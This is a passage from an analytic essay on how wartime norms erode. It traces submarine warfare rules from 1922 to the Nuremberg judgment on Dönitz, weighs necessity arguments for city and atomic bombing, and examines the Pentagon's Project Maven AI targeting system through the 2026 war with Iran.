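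Mallison and Mallison, in *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, compare the German war zones to the Allied blockade and see no reason to think that the guns of surface warships were more humane than torpedoes. But blockading ships rarely had to fire, because most merchant captains stopped when ordered. The comparison is stronger if it includes the German civilians who went hungry.

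After the war Britain proposed abolishing the submarine, which its delegate at the Washington conference of 1921–22 called "a weapon of murder and piracy". The other naval powers wanted to keep it and drafted rules instead. An American advisory committee predicted that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that attempted unlimited submarine warfare. When the Italian delegate asked for a definition of a merchant ship, the American Elihu Root replied that definitions would only weaken and confuse a term that everyone understood.

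The Washington draft never took effect, but its main rule returned in a treaty of 1930 and in the protocol of 1936, which Germany joined. A warship could not sink a merchant ship without first placing the passengers, crew and ship's papers in safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. The rule still did not define a merchant ship. The states had also dropped the Washington proposal to punish offenders as pirates, as Dönitz's lawyer later stressed in a speech in the Harvard Law School collection of Nuremberg documents.

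Germany put the protocol into its naval code and at first mostly followed it. Karl Dönitz, who commanded its submarines, explained at Nuremberg how that changed. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* is condensed from a report by three American naval officers who attended the trial. It compares the two navies in 1939 to boxers, each expecting the other to land the first foul blow and ready to retaliate at once. The table's dates come from that report, except for the October 17 order, whose date comes from Mallison and Mallison.

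| Date | What German submarines could now do | German justification |
|---|---|---|
| September 24, 1939 | Attack ships that used their radios when ordered to stop, and soon afterwards any that radioed on sighting a submarine | Radio reports made them part of British intelligence |
| October 17, 1939 | Attack all enemy merchant ships without warning | Britain was arming its merchant ships |
| October 29, 1939 | Attack passenger ships under escort | A ship in convoy gives up its right to a warning |
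| November 17, 1939 | Attack armed passenger liners | The liners carried guns |
| November 24, 1939 | Treat neutral ships in a declared danger zone as sailing at their own risk | The United States had already barred its own ships from the area, and the British blockade was illegal |
| Winter 1939–40 | Torpedo neutral ships without warning in some British coastal waters | None in public, since captains falsified their logs to suggest mines |
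| February 1940 | Attack neutral ships bound for enemy ports | The British blockade was illegal |

Most of these justifications referred to something Britain had actually done. On September 24 it had announced that it would arm all its merchant ships, and three days later the Admiralty planned to fit the faster ones with depth charges. Under a British handbook of 1938, captains could fire first if the enemy began sinking ships without warning. But retaliation has to come after the act it responds to, and the American observers found the evidence on timing far from clear. They also thought Germany clearly had an interest in posing as the injured party, because no navy could wage an effective submarine campaign while obeying the 1936 rule. The falsified logs suggest that the rule still had some influence in the winter of 1939–40, at least where neutral governments were watching.

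The United States took the same step in a single day, without escalating in stages as Germany had. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on December 7, 1941, hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the submarine officer Joel Ira Holwitt, describes the order as reversing a principle as old as the republic. The order was secret, so it gave neutral ships no warning, though few neutrals apart from the Soviet Union had ships in the area. Another review of the book, StrategyPage's *Book Review*, credits Holwitt with demolishing the common view that Pearl Harbor alone explains the decision. Naval planners had been discussing it during 1941, and after two years of German submarine warfare the policy was no longer new or shocking.

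### The judgment on Dönitz

The Nuremberg tribunal had to decide whether Dönitz had broken a rule that the victors had also broken. His lawyer sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the American commander in the Pacific. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes the lawyer's stated aim, which was to show that both navies had read the 1936 rule the same way and that the German conduct was therefore legal.

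The judges would not convict Dönitz for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but they found that sinking neutral ships without warning in declared zones violated the protocol. Its drafters had known about such zones from the First World War and had made no exception for them. Even so, the judges did not base any of his ten-year sentence on submarine warfare, citing Nimitz's answers about the Pacific and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway.

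Mallison and Mallison think the finding on neutral ships was wrong. Britain had pressed most neutral shipping into its war effort by denying port facilities to any ship without a British warrant, and many neutral ships sailed in British convoys. They also argue that the protocol does not mention zones, which could just as well mean that zones were lawful. Their point about convoys is good, but this second argument is weaker because the protocol lists two exceptions and zones are not one of them.

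The judges also considered Dönitz's orders about survivors. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the troopship Laconia, and its crew then discovered that the ship was carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. The captain radioed for help in plain language and promised not to attack any ship that came. Dönitz sent more submarines. The crew of an American bomber found one of them towing lifeboats and showing a red cross, asked their base for instructions, and attacked. The next day Dönitz forbade his crews to rescue anyone, except people with useful information. He told them to be harsh and to remember that the enemy's bombing of German cities spared neither women nor children, so reprisals in the air became an argument for harshness at sea. The attack on the rescuers was hard to excuse, but the policy was older. By early 1940 captains were already under a standing order not to pick up survivors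 or worry about lifeboats. The tribunal strongly censured the 1942 order as ambiguous but did not find that Dönitz had ordered the killing of survivors.

The 1936 rule formally remained in place, but it now protected far fewer ships because it no longer covered armed merchant ships or ships in convoy, which made up much of the shipping in a large war. This is one of the clearer cases of norm erosion as defined here, because the navies on both sides reinterpreted the rule to permit most of what its drafters had meant to forbid.

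### The slippery slope

People who fear gradual escalation usually make a slippery-slope argument. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. The first step is close to accepted practice and would be tolerable if everything stopped there.
2. Each later step is about as close to the one before it, so people who accepted one have no good reason to refuse the next.
3. Nothing else will stop them.
4. The last step is intolerable.

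The conclusion is that they should refuse the first step.

The second premise is logically wrong, because small differences add up and someone can object to the total, but it is more plausible as a description of how people think. A staff officer in September 1939 who had approved attacks on ships that radioed after being ordered to stop would not have found it much worse to attack ships that radioed a few minutes earlier.

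The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and there are several cases against it. In March 1940 a German raid on the naval base at Scapa Flow killed a civilian in Orkney. Three nights later the British bombed a German seaplane base on the island of Sylt, openly as a reprisal, and that exchange ended there. Germany's 1916 promise to the United States restrained its submarines for about nine months, until German leaders decided that they could defeat Britain before American troops arrived in numbers. The European powers did not use gas against each other on the battlefields of the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation.

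The treatment of survivors is a more mixed case. In January 1942 Hitler told the Japanese ambassador that submarines would have to surface and shoot at the lifeboats. The American observers at Nuremberg found no sign that such an order was ever issued. But a British court convicted a flotilla commander, Karl-Heinz Moehle, who had passed on the 1942 order against rescuing survivors and had added examples that approved of killing them. Most German crews did not go from leaving people in the water to shooting them. That distinction is easy to see, although some of their superiors blurred it.

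In 1916 an outside power could punish the next step, and in the lifeboat case any sailor could recognize a difference in kind. By late 1939 the duty to warn merchant ships had neither safeguard. Nobody had defined which ships it covered, and Germany had little to fear from most of the neutrals it was harming. The slippery-slope argument therefore seems sound only when safeguards like these are missing. Refusing the first step is not the only remedy, because a clear line further along can also work. Refusing it can also make a rule harder to sustain. A rule that forbade attacks on every merchant ship, including those in armed convoys, would have been even less likely to survive the war than the one states had.

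The argument also assumes that leaders drift into escalation without planning it. But Dönitz admitted at Nuremberg that he had his plans ready, and Stark's order followed months of discussion. When leaders have already chosen their goal, small steps mainly help them bring other people along. Refusing the first step might then only have made the leaders look for another pretext.

### Project Maven, from drone video to a permanent program

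Project Maven raises the same question about drift and planning. Deputy Secretary Robert Work assigned the new team its first task in a memo of April 26, 2017, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). The team was to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against the Islamic State. Software would detect and classify objects, initially 38 kinds according to the Department of Defense, and alert an analyst. Breaking Defense (2017) wrote that this was no "AI with its finger on the launch button". But the memo also directed the team to bring similar technology to other areas of defense intelligence once the video work had succeeded.

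The memo did not mention targeting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project, told The Wire China that for several years the word did not come up even in internal discussions. Yet some of the founders told her they had always had targeting in mind. They avoided the subject partly because Maven was an intelligence project and targeting belonged to operations, and they did not want the project to fail before it started.

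In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Maven, according to *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026). The protest led Google not to renew its contract, but it did not change the project's direction. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, took his idea to Palantir, and it became the Maven Smart System. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the idea as a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and target it.

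Maven's first big operational test came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American staff used it to find Russian forces and passed the locations to the Ukrainians, sometimes within seconds. Manson reports that the staff called these locations "points of information" to stay just short of the legal definition of a target.

Maven then grew through contracts and memos. In May 2024 a five-year contract extended the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or field (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion, according to *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (Reuters, in Free Malaysia Today, 2026). On March 9, 2026, during the war with Iran,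 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, with stable long-term funding, by the end of September. He also moved its oversight from an intelligence agency to the Pentagon's AI office. By then every combatant command was using it, as *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports.

Officials said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. But he cites a Reuters article from March, before the campaign had reached that number, so Stanley's statement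 is the better evidence. Neither explains what "helped" or "supported" means, and it could be anything from finding a target to showing its position on a map. Maven is now also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), which have little to do with protecting civilians.

### Is a growing mission a form of erosion?

In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that it is. They describe how the line between assisting a human decision and delegating it blurred as Maven's role spread from helping analysts to the whole targeting cycle. They think that software which flags suspicious patterns widens what an army considers targetable. *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* (Bode 2023) offers a theory of how this could happen without anyone announcing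 a new rule. Armed forces repeat a way of working, often out of public view, until it seems normal and shapes what people regard as appropriate. Such practices may "gradually, incrementally, and silently erode" the existing order. On this theory, a standard for how much human control is enough could emerge from routine use at a command headquarters without any government defending it in public.

The reply is that senior officials authorized each expansion and people remained in command. Work's memo put the office of the Pentagon's general counsel on the steering group, and Feinberg signed the 2026 order. Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. The Cipher Brief, reviewing Manson's book, compares Maven to a rifle and says the talent is in the Marine who holds it. This reply is partly right, since a general who approves a strike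 with Maven's help is as responsible for it as if the target had come from a paper file.

But authorization does not settle how much a commander must check a machine's suggestions. The public decisions of 2024 to 2026 were mostly about money, users and which office should be in charge, and in none of them did an official publicly set a required amount of checking. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies whether a person or a program proposed it, but it sets no specific amount of checking for either. Human command did not prevent escalation at sea either, since admirals had authorized nearly every step.

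An army can use a program for 20 tasks instead of one and still attack only the people it was allowed to attack before, so a growing mission is not norm erosion in itself. It becomes erosion if the standard for verifying a target falls as the tool moves from one task to the next. There is some reason to worry that it will. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms trained on desert footage dropped to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, and that in Ukraine they could not recognize objects in snow or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret. Retraining brought the scores back up, but it took time. People who trust a tool because it worked in one place may keep trusting it in another where it has not been shown to work. The first live trials were in places such as Somalia, Iraq and Afghanistan, because American drones were already filming there. People in poor and distant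 countries were therefore again the first to live with the errors of a new technology, and Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after it was introduced.

In a Pacific war, the standard could be lowered openly. Manson describes an argument she has heard for accepting less accurate algorithms there. The argument is that once commercial ships have had time to leave a section of sea, everything still inside it counts as hostile, so the software needs only to detect that something is there. Germany used similar reasoning for its danger zones of 1939, and the Nuremberg judges rejected it for neutral ships. This is only an argument so far, and the open ocean has far fewer civilians than a city. But a fishing crew whose radio had failed would be presumed hostile because it was still in the area.

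Maven currently has no agreed point at which its expansion must pause. Hudson proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the system in similar missions until an independent review had examined the data and the approvals. Commanders might become slower to find such evidence credible if they stood to lose a tool in the middle of a war, so someone outside the chain of command would have to make that finding. A House defense bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack but, unlike Hudson's proposal, would not require automatic suspension.

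## Claims of necessity

The American observers at Dönitz's trial thought that submarines could not obey the 1936 rule and still be effective. This is a claim of necessity, meaning that the war required the breach. Defenders of city bombing made much the same claim, and officials now make milder versions of it for AI targeting. But "necessity" has several meanings, and only one is part of the law.

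### Necessity inside and outside the law

In law, military necessity permits an armed force to do what is needed to defeat the enemy, as long as no rule forbids it. The US Army's Lieber Code of 1863 defined necessary measures as those that are both indispensable and lawful. The principle therefore mostly limits what armies may do. Soldiers who burn a farmer's barn for no military purpose act unlawfully even if nobody is hurt. A few rules contain an exception for necessity. For example, the Hague Regulations of 1907 let an army destroy enemy property when the needs of war imperatively demand it. The ban on attacking civilians has no such exception, because the states that wrote it had already taken military needs into account.

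Before the First World War, some German jurists defended a very different doctrine, called *Kriegsraison* after a saying that the reason of war comes before the customs of war. On this view, a commander in serious trouble could set aside any rule, for instance by killing prisoners whom his troops could neither guard nor feed. He would also decide for himself whether the trouble was serious enough, so the rules would bind him only when obeying them caused him little difficulty. American judges at Nuremberg rejected the doctrine in 1948, in a trial of German generals who had ordered the killing of hostages. They held that armies must follow the law even if it means losing a battle or the war.

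The American political philosopher Michael Walzer proposed a much narrower exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). It applies in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrowed from Winston Churchill, when a people faces imminent destruction. Walzer's argument is moral, not legal, but the International Court of Justice came close to it in 1996. The court declined, by its president's casting vote, to decide whether a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake.

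Another claim is that a harsher war is shorter and therefore kinder. The Lieber Code itself includes the line "Sharp wars are brief." In 1880 the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke wrote that the greatest kindness in war was to end it quickly. He rejected the St Petersburg Declaration's principle that weakening the enemy's forces was the only legitimate aim. An army can make this claim without an emergency, even when it is winning comfortably.

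### Walzer's argument

Walzer's reasoning has five premises:

1. Civilians have a right not to be attacked, and leaders may not override it merely because doing so would save more lives in total.
2. Some defeats are far worse than ordinary ones, because the victor would massacre or enslave a whole people.
3. A defeat of that kind is imminent.
4. Attacking civilians offers a real chance of preventing it, and nothing else does.
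5. Leaders may not give up their own community's survival to respect the rights of outsiders.

He concludes that leaders may then attack civilians, but only until the emergency passes. He thinks they still do wrong and should carry the guilt for it. The first premise separates his position from the claim about short wars, because it means that saving more lives than an attack takes is not enough to justify the attack.

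Philosophers have mostly attacked the fifth premise. Walzer denies that someone may kill an innocent bystander to save his own life, and critics such as C. A. J. Coady ask why a state may do what a person may not. Walzer answers that a community connects the living with their ancestors and descendants, so its destruction is a greater loss than the deaths of its current members. Anyone who thinks states matter only because of the people in them will find this hard to accept.

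Leaders judge their own emergencies, and almost any government at war can describe defeat as the end of the nation. Unless someone checks the third and fourth premises against evidence, the exception could become Kriegsraison in practice.

### Britain in 1940 and 1941

Walzer's best case for necessity is Britain after the fall of France in June 1940. The premise that defeat would be catastrophic is easy to grant, given what Nazi rule meant for the people under it. Britain had no army on the continent and no prospect of landing one. Churchill told his cabinet that September that bombers alone provided the means of victory.

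The third premise is less certain. Hitler postponed the invasion of Britain indefinitely in mid-September 1940, but British leaders could not be sure he had given up. They feared another attempt in the spring, and submarines were sinking ships faster than British yards could replace them. It seems reasonable to judge leaders by what they could have known, and on that basis the danger was still close in early 1941.

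The fourth premise is the weakest. In August 1941 a British official, David Butt, compared crews' reports with photographs taken during raids. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. Defenders of the bombing reply that this is why the air force turned to whole cities, because it could reliably find nothing smaller at night. They add that giving up would have left Britain with no way to hurt Germany and might have discouraged the Americans from helping.

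The Butt report explains why crews aimed at cities, but it does not show that bombing cities could prevent a German victory. The fighters and the navy were preventing one. Walzer accepted that leaders in such danger might have to gamble, committing a definite crime in the hope of averting an immeasurable evil. But even a gamble needs some chance of success, and the bomber force of 1941 had little chance of preventing a German victory.

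### Britain after 1942

By the start of 1942 Britain had the Soviet Union and the United States on its side, and the Red Army had stopped the Germans outside Moscow. Most of the German civilians who died in air raids died after that. Walzer concludes that necessity did not justify those deaths, because the emergency had passed long before the bombing reached its peak.

The date when Walzer's exception stopped applying is open to argument. German armies were advancing again in the summer of 1942, and a Soviet collapse would have put Britain back in danger. The philosopher John Rawls, who accepted the exception, thought it might have lasted until the German defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943. He did not think it could cover the destruction of Dresden in February 1945.

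Defenders of the later raids point out that until June 1944 bombing was the main way to attack Germany itself, and that it kept thousands of fighters and anti-aircraft guns away from the Russian front. This was a real military benefit, but Germany also had to defend its oil plants and aircraft factories, so the benefit did not depend on aiming at people's homes. In March 1945 Churchill drafted a note suggesting a review of the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror", though he withdrew it after the air staff protested.

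### The atomic bombs

The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed roughly 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year, most of them civilians. In the classic defense of the bombings, published in 1947, former secretary of war Henry Stimson wrote that an invasion of Japan might have cost American forces alone more than a million casualties. Historians have since found that planners in June 1945 were using much lower figures, but those still implied tens of thousands of American deaths. Many Japanese civilians would have died too, as they had on Okinawa. Richard Frank and other historians add that people under Japanese occupation, above all in China, were dying in numbers of perhaps 100,000 or more a month. Japan's leaders were still evenly split over surrender after the second bomb, and the emperor had to break the tie.

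Critics say that the United States had alternatives to both bombing and invasion. It could have offered earlier to let the emperor keep his throne, as he did after the surrender. It could have waited to see how Japan responded to the Soviet declaration of war, which came two days after Hiroshima. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that the Soviet attack mattered more to Japan's leaders than the bombs did. The three days between the bombs also left Japan's government little time to respond to the first.

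The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry into what Allied bombing had achieved, reported in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the atomic bombs, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Critics of the atomic bombings often cite this conclusion, but Barton Bernstein and others found that the inquiry's own interviews with Japanese officials did not justify so much confidence. The prediction also assumed that the blockade and the fire raids would continue, which would have killed a great many civilians as well.

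None of this makes the atomic bombings a response to a supreme emergency. Japan could no longer threaten the United States with conquest, so the second and third premises both fail. The defense of the bombings is instead that a harsher attack shortened the war. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's plan to give President Truman an honorary degree in 1956, thought that no such calculation could excuse killing the innocent as a means to an end. Defenders of the bombings who reject her view still need to show that no less deadly option would have ended the war about as soon, and the evidence does not settle whether one would have.

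### Does bombing civilians work?

All these defenses assume that bombing civilians helps to win wars, since bombing that doesn't help cannot be necessary. But an attack could work and still be unnecessary if something else would have worked as well.

The Strategic Bombing Survey tested the assumption in Germany by interviewing more than 3,700 German civilians in the summer of 1945. Bombing had made people tired, frightened and fatalistic, but they had kept going to work. Beyond a certain point, heavier bombing of a town lowered morale little further. In Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, the law-of-war scholar Michael Schmitt recalls the survey's finding that German arms production kept rising through 1944. Later attacks on oil and transport did hurt the war economy.

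Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, studied more than 30 air campaigns for *Bombing to Win* (1996). He compared four ways of coercing an enemy: punishing civilians, threatening gradually worse punishment, killing leaders, and denial, which means convincing the enemy that its military plan cannot succeed. Denial had by far the best record. He also argued that Japan surrendered because it no longer had a workable plan to defend the home islands. Early in the 2026 war he told CBS News, in *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result in regime change in Iran, expert warns*, that states had been trying for over a century to topple governments with air power alone and that "it has never worked". One reason, according to an analysis from the Stimson Center (2026), a Washington think tank, is that people under attack tend to unite, even behind leaders they hate.

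Bombing cities has sometimes led to a quick surrender. After bombing Rotterdam in May 1940, Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht too, and the Dutch army surrendered that day. But Germany was already overrunning the Netherlands, and the Dutch commander knew he could not stop it. Walzer's argument needs a case in which killing civilians from the air rescued a country that was otherwise losing, and such a case is hard to find.

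### When states target civilians

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (2006), Alexander Downes examined why governments keep attacking civilians even though bombing them rarely works. Using data on wars between states from 1816 to 2003, he recorded whether each country in each war had adopted a strategy of attacking civilians or using force indiscriminately, then tested which features of the war and the country predicted it. According to the summary of his explanation in *To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (Baker 2023), states do this when they are desperate to win and to reduce their own losses, or when they want to conquer territory. The main statistical sign of desperation was a war of attrition, in which neither side can win quickly. Democracies were no more restrained than other states. In wars of attrition they were, if anything, more likely to target civilians, perhaps because voters object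 to heavy losses among their own troops.

Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Sarah Croco reached similar results in *Covenants without the Sword* (2006), which estimated how many civilians each state intentionally killed in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003. The numbers were significantly higher in long wars, in wars of attrition or against guerrillas, and in wars for expansive aims. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not intentionally kill fewer civilians than states that had not.

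*Draining the Sea* (2004), an earlier study by Valentino, Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, covered 147 wars between 1945 and 2000, including civil wars. It defined mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Governments were far more likely to commit mass killing when they faced a strong guerrilla movement with wide civilian support.

These studies show when governments think that killing civilians will help them, but not whether they are right. Cause and effect may also run both ways, since attacks on civilians can make an enemy fight longer and so prolong the war. The finding about treaties is weak evidence about today's rules on bombing, because those date only from 1977. But the pattern counts against leaving necessity to the judgment of governments. Conquest, one of the motives for killing civilians, has nothing to do with necessity. Governments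 appeal to necessity most when a war is going badly, which is when they have most reason to exaggerate what an attack could achieve.

### What the American public would accept

Public opinion might restrain a democracy where treaties do not. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, according to History News Network, and by 2015 46% did. Americans may have come to reject attacks on civilians, or they may have judged the bombings differently because Japan was now an ally and the war was long over.

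For an experiment reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans in July 2015 to read an invented news story about a war with Iran. In the story, as recounted in The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor. The president could continue a ground war that would kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or destroy an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. One group read that a nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, another that it would kill two million, and a third that a conventional strike would kill 100,000.

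Just over 59% said they would approve of the nuclear strike, whether it killed 100,000 people or two million. Approval of the conventional strike was higher, at about two-thirds. The death toll had some effect on which strike people preferred, with 56% choosing the nuclear one at 100,000 deaths and 48% at two million. Stanford News (2017) reported that support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who favored the death penalty for murder. The Harvard Crimson (2017) described another version in which respondents could also choose an equally effective diplomatic settlement. Fewer people then chose to bomb, though a large minority still did.

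Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key part of the experiment with changes to the questions. They concluded that Americans strongly believe it is wrong to target civilians and that a majority would probably oppose such an attack in real life. People who first had to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve of the strike, even if they knew little about the law, according to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches. In a reprint by Iran Daily, Carpenter writes that support fell dramatically after even slight changes to the format. The two pairs of researchers continued the argument in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a published exchange by Sagan, Valentino and colleagues.

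Both results may be correct. Many Americans seem to believe in protecting civilians but abandon that belief when their only choice is between a foreign city and their own soldiers. Which result better predicts opinion in a real war depends on how leaders and journalists would present the decision. Carpenter and Montgomery assume that someone would raise the law, which is likely, but a president who wanted to bomb would have good reason to talk about the soldiers instead. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that experiments begun in 2019, using variations of the same scenario, again found substantial support for the strike. In that scenario the United States would win the war with or without the strike, so respondents who supported it were approving the deaths of up to two million people on grounds far weaker than Walzer's.

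### The race with rivals

The necessity claims for AI targeting are more modest. Their proponents ask armed forces to accept more risk of error in order to adopt the software quickly, but none of them publicly asks for permission to kill civilians.

One claim is that rivals will otherwise get ahead. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). His memo describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Under Secretary Emil Michael made the same point in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, saying that "Speed defines victory in the AI era." The memo tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. New commercial models must reach troops within 30 days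 of their public release. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute, and the memo lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove.

The memo does not adopt Kriegsraison, because it asks for models that the military can put to "any lawful use", and the board cannot waive a statute. But the law leaves much of the checking to internal policy, which the board can set aside. Officials must report every month on how fast they deploy AI, but the public text of the memo contains no measure of civilian harm.

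The fear of rivals is reasonable. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, harshly criticizes the bombing of Iran, yet he too expects that rivals would exploit any country that restrained its AI unilaterally. In a war with China, a fleet that took minutes longer to recognize incoming missiles might lose ships. That risk justifies having fast software and testing it, but not approving targets quickly in a war against a much weaker country. And if China speeds up because the United States has, and the United States then cites China to justify its own speed, both may end up with fewer checks and no advantage.

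### Too much data to read

A second argument is that analysts cannot read everything their sensors collect, so without software they would miss both targets and threats. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force cites a wartime example from the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. If so, it probably saved aircrews' lives, and it is hard to see how it would have harmed civilians.

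The argument is less convincing for target lists. When software finds more possible targets than staff can verify, a commander can check them less carefully or attack fewer of them. The amount of data does not force either choice, and the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target favors attacking fewer. A lack of data is also not always the problem. When the Americans struck the school in Minab, they already had satellite images that could have corrected their file. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that AI could help catch such mistakes, but that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

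### Tempo and the war with Iran

The most ambitious argument is that speed wins wars, because an army that observes, decides and strikes faster than its enemy can respond will hit the enemy again before it has recovered. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI let American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". The argument resembles the old claim that harsh wars are short, but it relies on the number of strikes per day rather than on harshness.

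American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, and the attacks that day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Cooper says the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders.

The later results were much worse for the United States. Khamenei's son succeeded him, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had been open before the war. In *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, Turse (2026) judged in June that President Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (Breaking Defense, 2026), a July opinion article, called the deal then under negotiation "a draw at best". In November, *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* (The Jerusalem Post) reported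 American estimates that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, more than half its prewar stock, and could build about 50 more a month. Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers late that month.

CENTCOM chief Cooper told Washington that two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz had hit most of the targets chosen for that campaign, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), which is based on reporting by Axios. About 20% of the targets from the original war plan remained, but he saw no point in continuing limited strikes unless the president decided to return to major combat. Trump paused the bombing on July 24 and announced another round on August 2. Reports in July that the Americans had run out of targets therefore overstated the shortage, but the Americans had found that they could destroy listed targets faster than the strikes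 changed Iran's behavior.

According to Schmitt, the opening attack outpaced Iran's leaders, but no other operation was ready to exploit their confusion, so the advantage soon faded. Killing Khamenei on the first night also used up the greatest threat the Americans could make and showed the survivors that they were fighting for their lives. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

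The software does not deserve all the blame for this. Better strategy might have made good use of the same tempo, and a slower campaign might have led to more American deaths without reopening the strait. The war shows that speed was not enough, even with complete control of the air, though it does not prove that speed is useless. It also gives little support to the idea that careful checking would have prevented an American victory.

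Whether speed is necessary depends largely on the target. A truck carrying a missile may fire and drive away within minutes, and an analyst who spends an hour checking it may let the missile reach a city. Buildings don't move, and the United States chose the day the war began, so its analysts could have compared their files on the Minab site with recent images in the weeks before, when no enemy action required them to hurry.

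## Widening the definition of a legitimate target

A government that claims military necessity admits that it wants an exception to the rule against attacking civilians. It can avoid that admission by keeping the rule and widening what counts as a legitimate target. The rule then stays in the manuals, and officials can repeat it in good faith, but it protects fewer people and things.

Attackers can widen the definition of a legitimate target to include more objects or more people. They might start with a tank factory, then add the steelworks that supplies it, the power station that supplies the steelworks, and finally the workers' houses. They might also add people who do no fighting, such as factory workers, suspected members of an armed group, or any man of fighting age who is nearby. Today's law is stricter about people than about objects. A building can become a military objective because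 of its use, but a woman who assembles shells is still a civilian. An air force may bomb the factory while she is in it, if the attack is proportionate, but it may not target her at home.

Some widening is legitimate. If an army moves its communications onto a civilian telephone network, the telephone exchange becomes a military objective, and an attacker who calls it one is applying the rule correctly. Widening becomes a problem when a new category also includes much that has little to do with fighting.

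### How Britain came to aim at houses

Before the Second World War, British officials read "military objective" narrowly. The unratified Hague rules of 1923 had limited lawful targets to military forces, works and depots, well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use. They also forbade attacking such a target if crews could hit it only by bombing civilians indiscriminately. In August 1938 the head of Bomber Command warned that raids on German aircraft factories would kill people living nearby. The Air Council replied that at the start of a war he must attack only objectives "manifestly and unmistakably military on the narrowest interpretation of the term".

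In *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off*, Gray uses this correspondence to defend the RAF against the charge that its leaders had always meant to burn cities. He argues convincingly that they took legal advice seriously. But the same files show that in 1939, before the war began, representatives of the armed services outlined instructions in two stages, the first with a very narrow definition of "military objective" and the second with a broader one. The chief of the air staff had already predicted that the narrow rules would not last long.

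The broader definition of a legitimate target came after a technical failure. German fighters shot down too many bombers by day, so the RAF flew mostly at night and had only the crews' word for what they had hit. By 1941 some aircraft carried cameras that took a photograph when the bombs fell. David Butt, the civil servant whose findings undercut the case for necessity, compared 633 photographs from June and July with the crews' claims. His report of August 18, 1941, covered only crews whom the RAF had credited with attacking their target.

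| Where or when | Credited crews who came within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All raids | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
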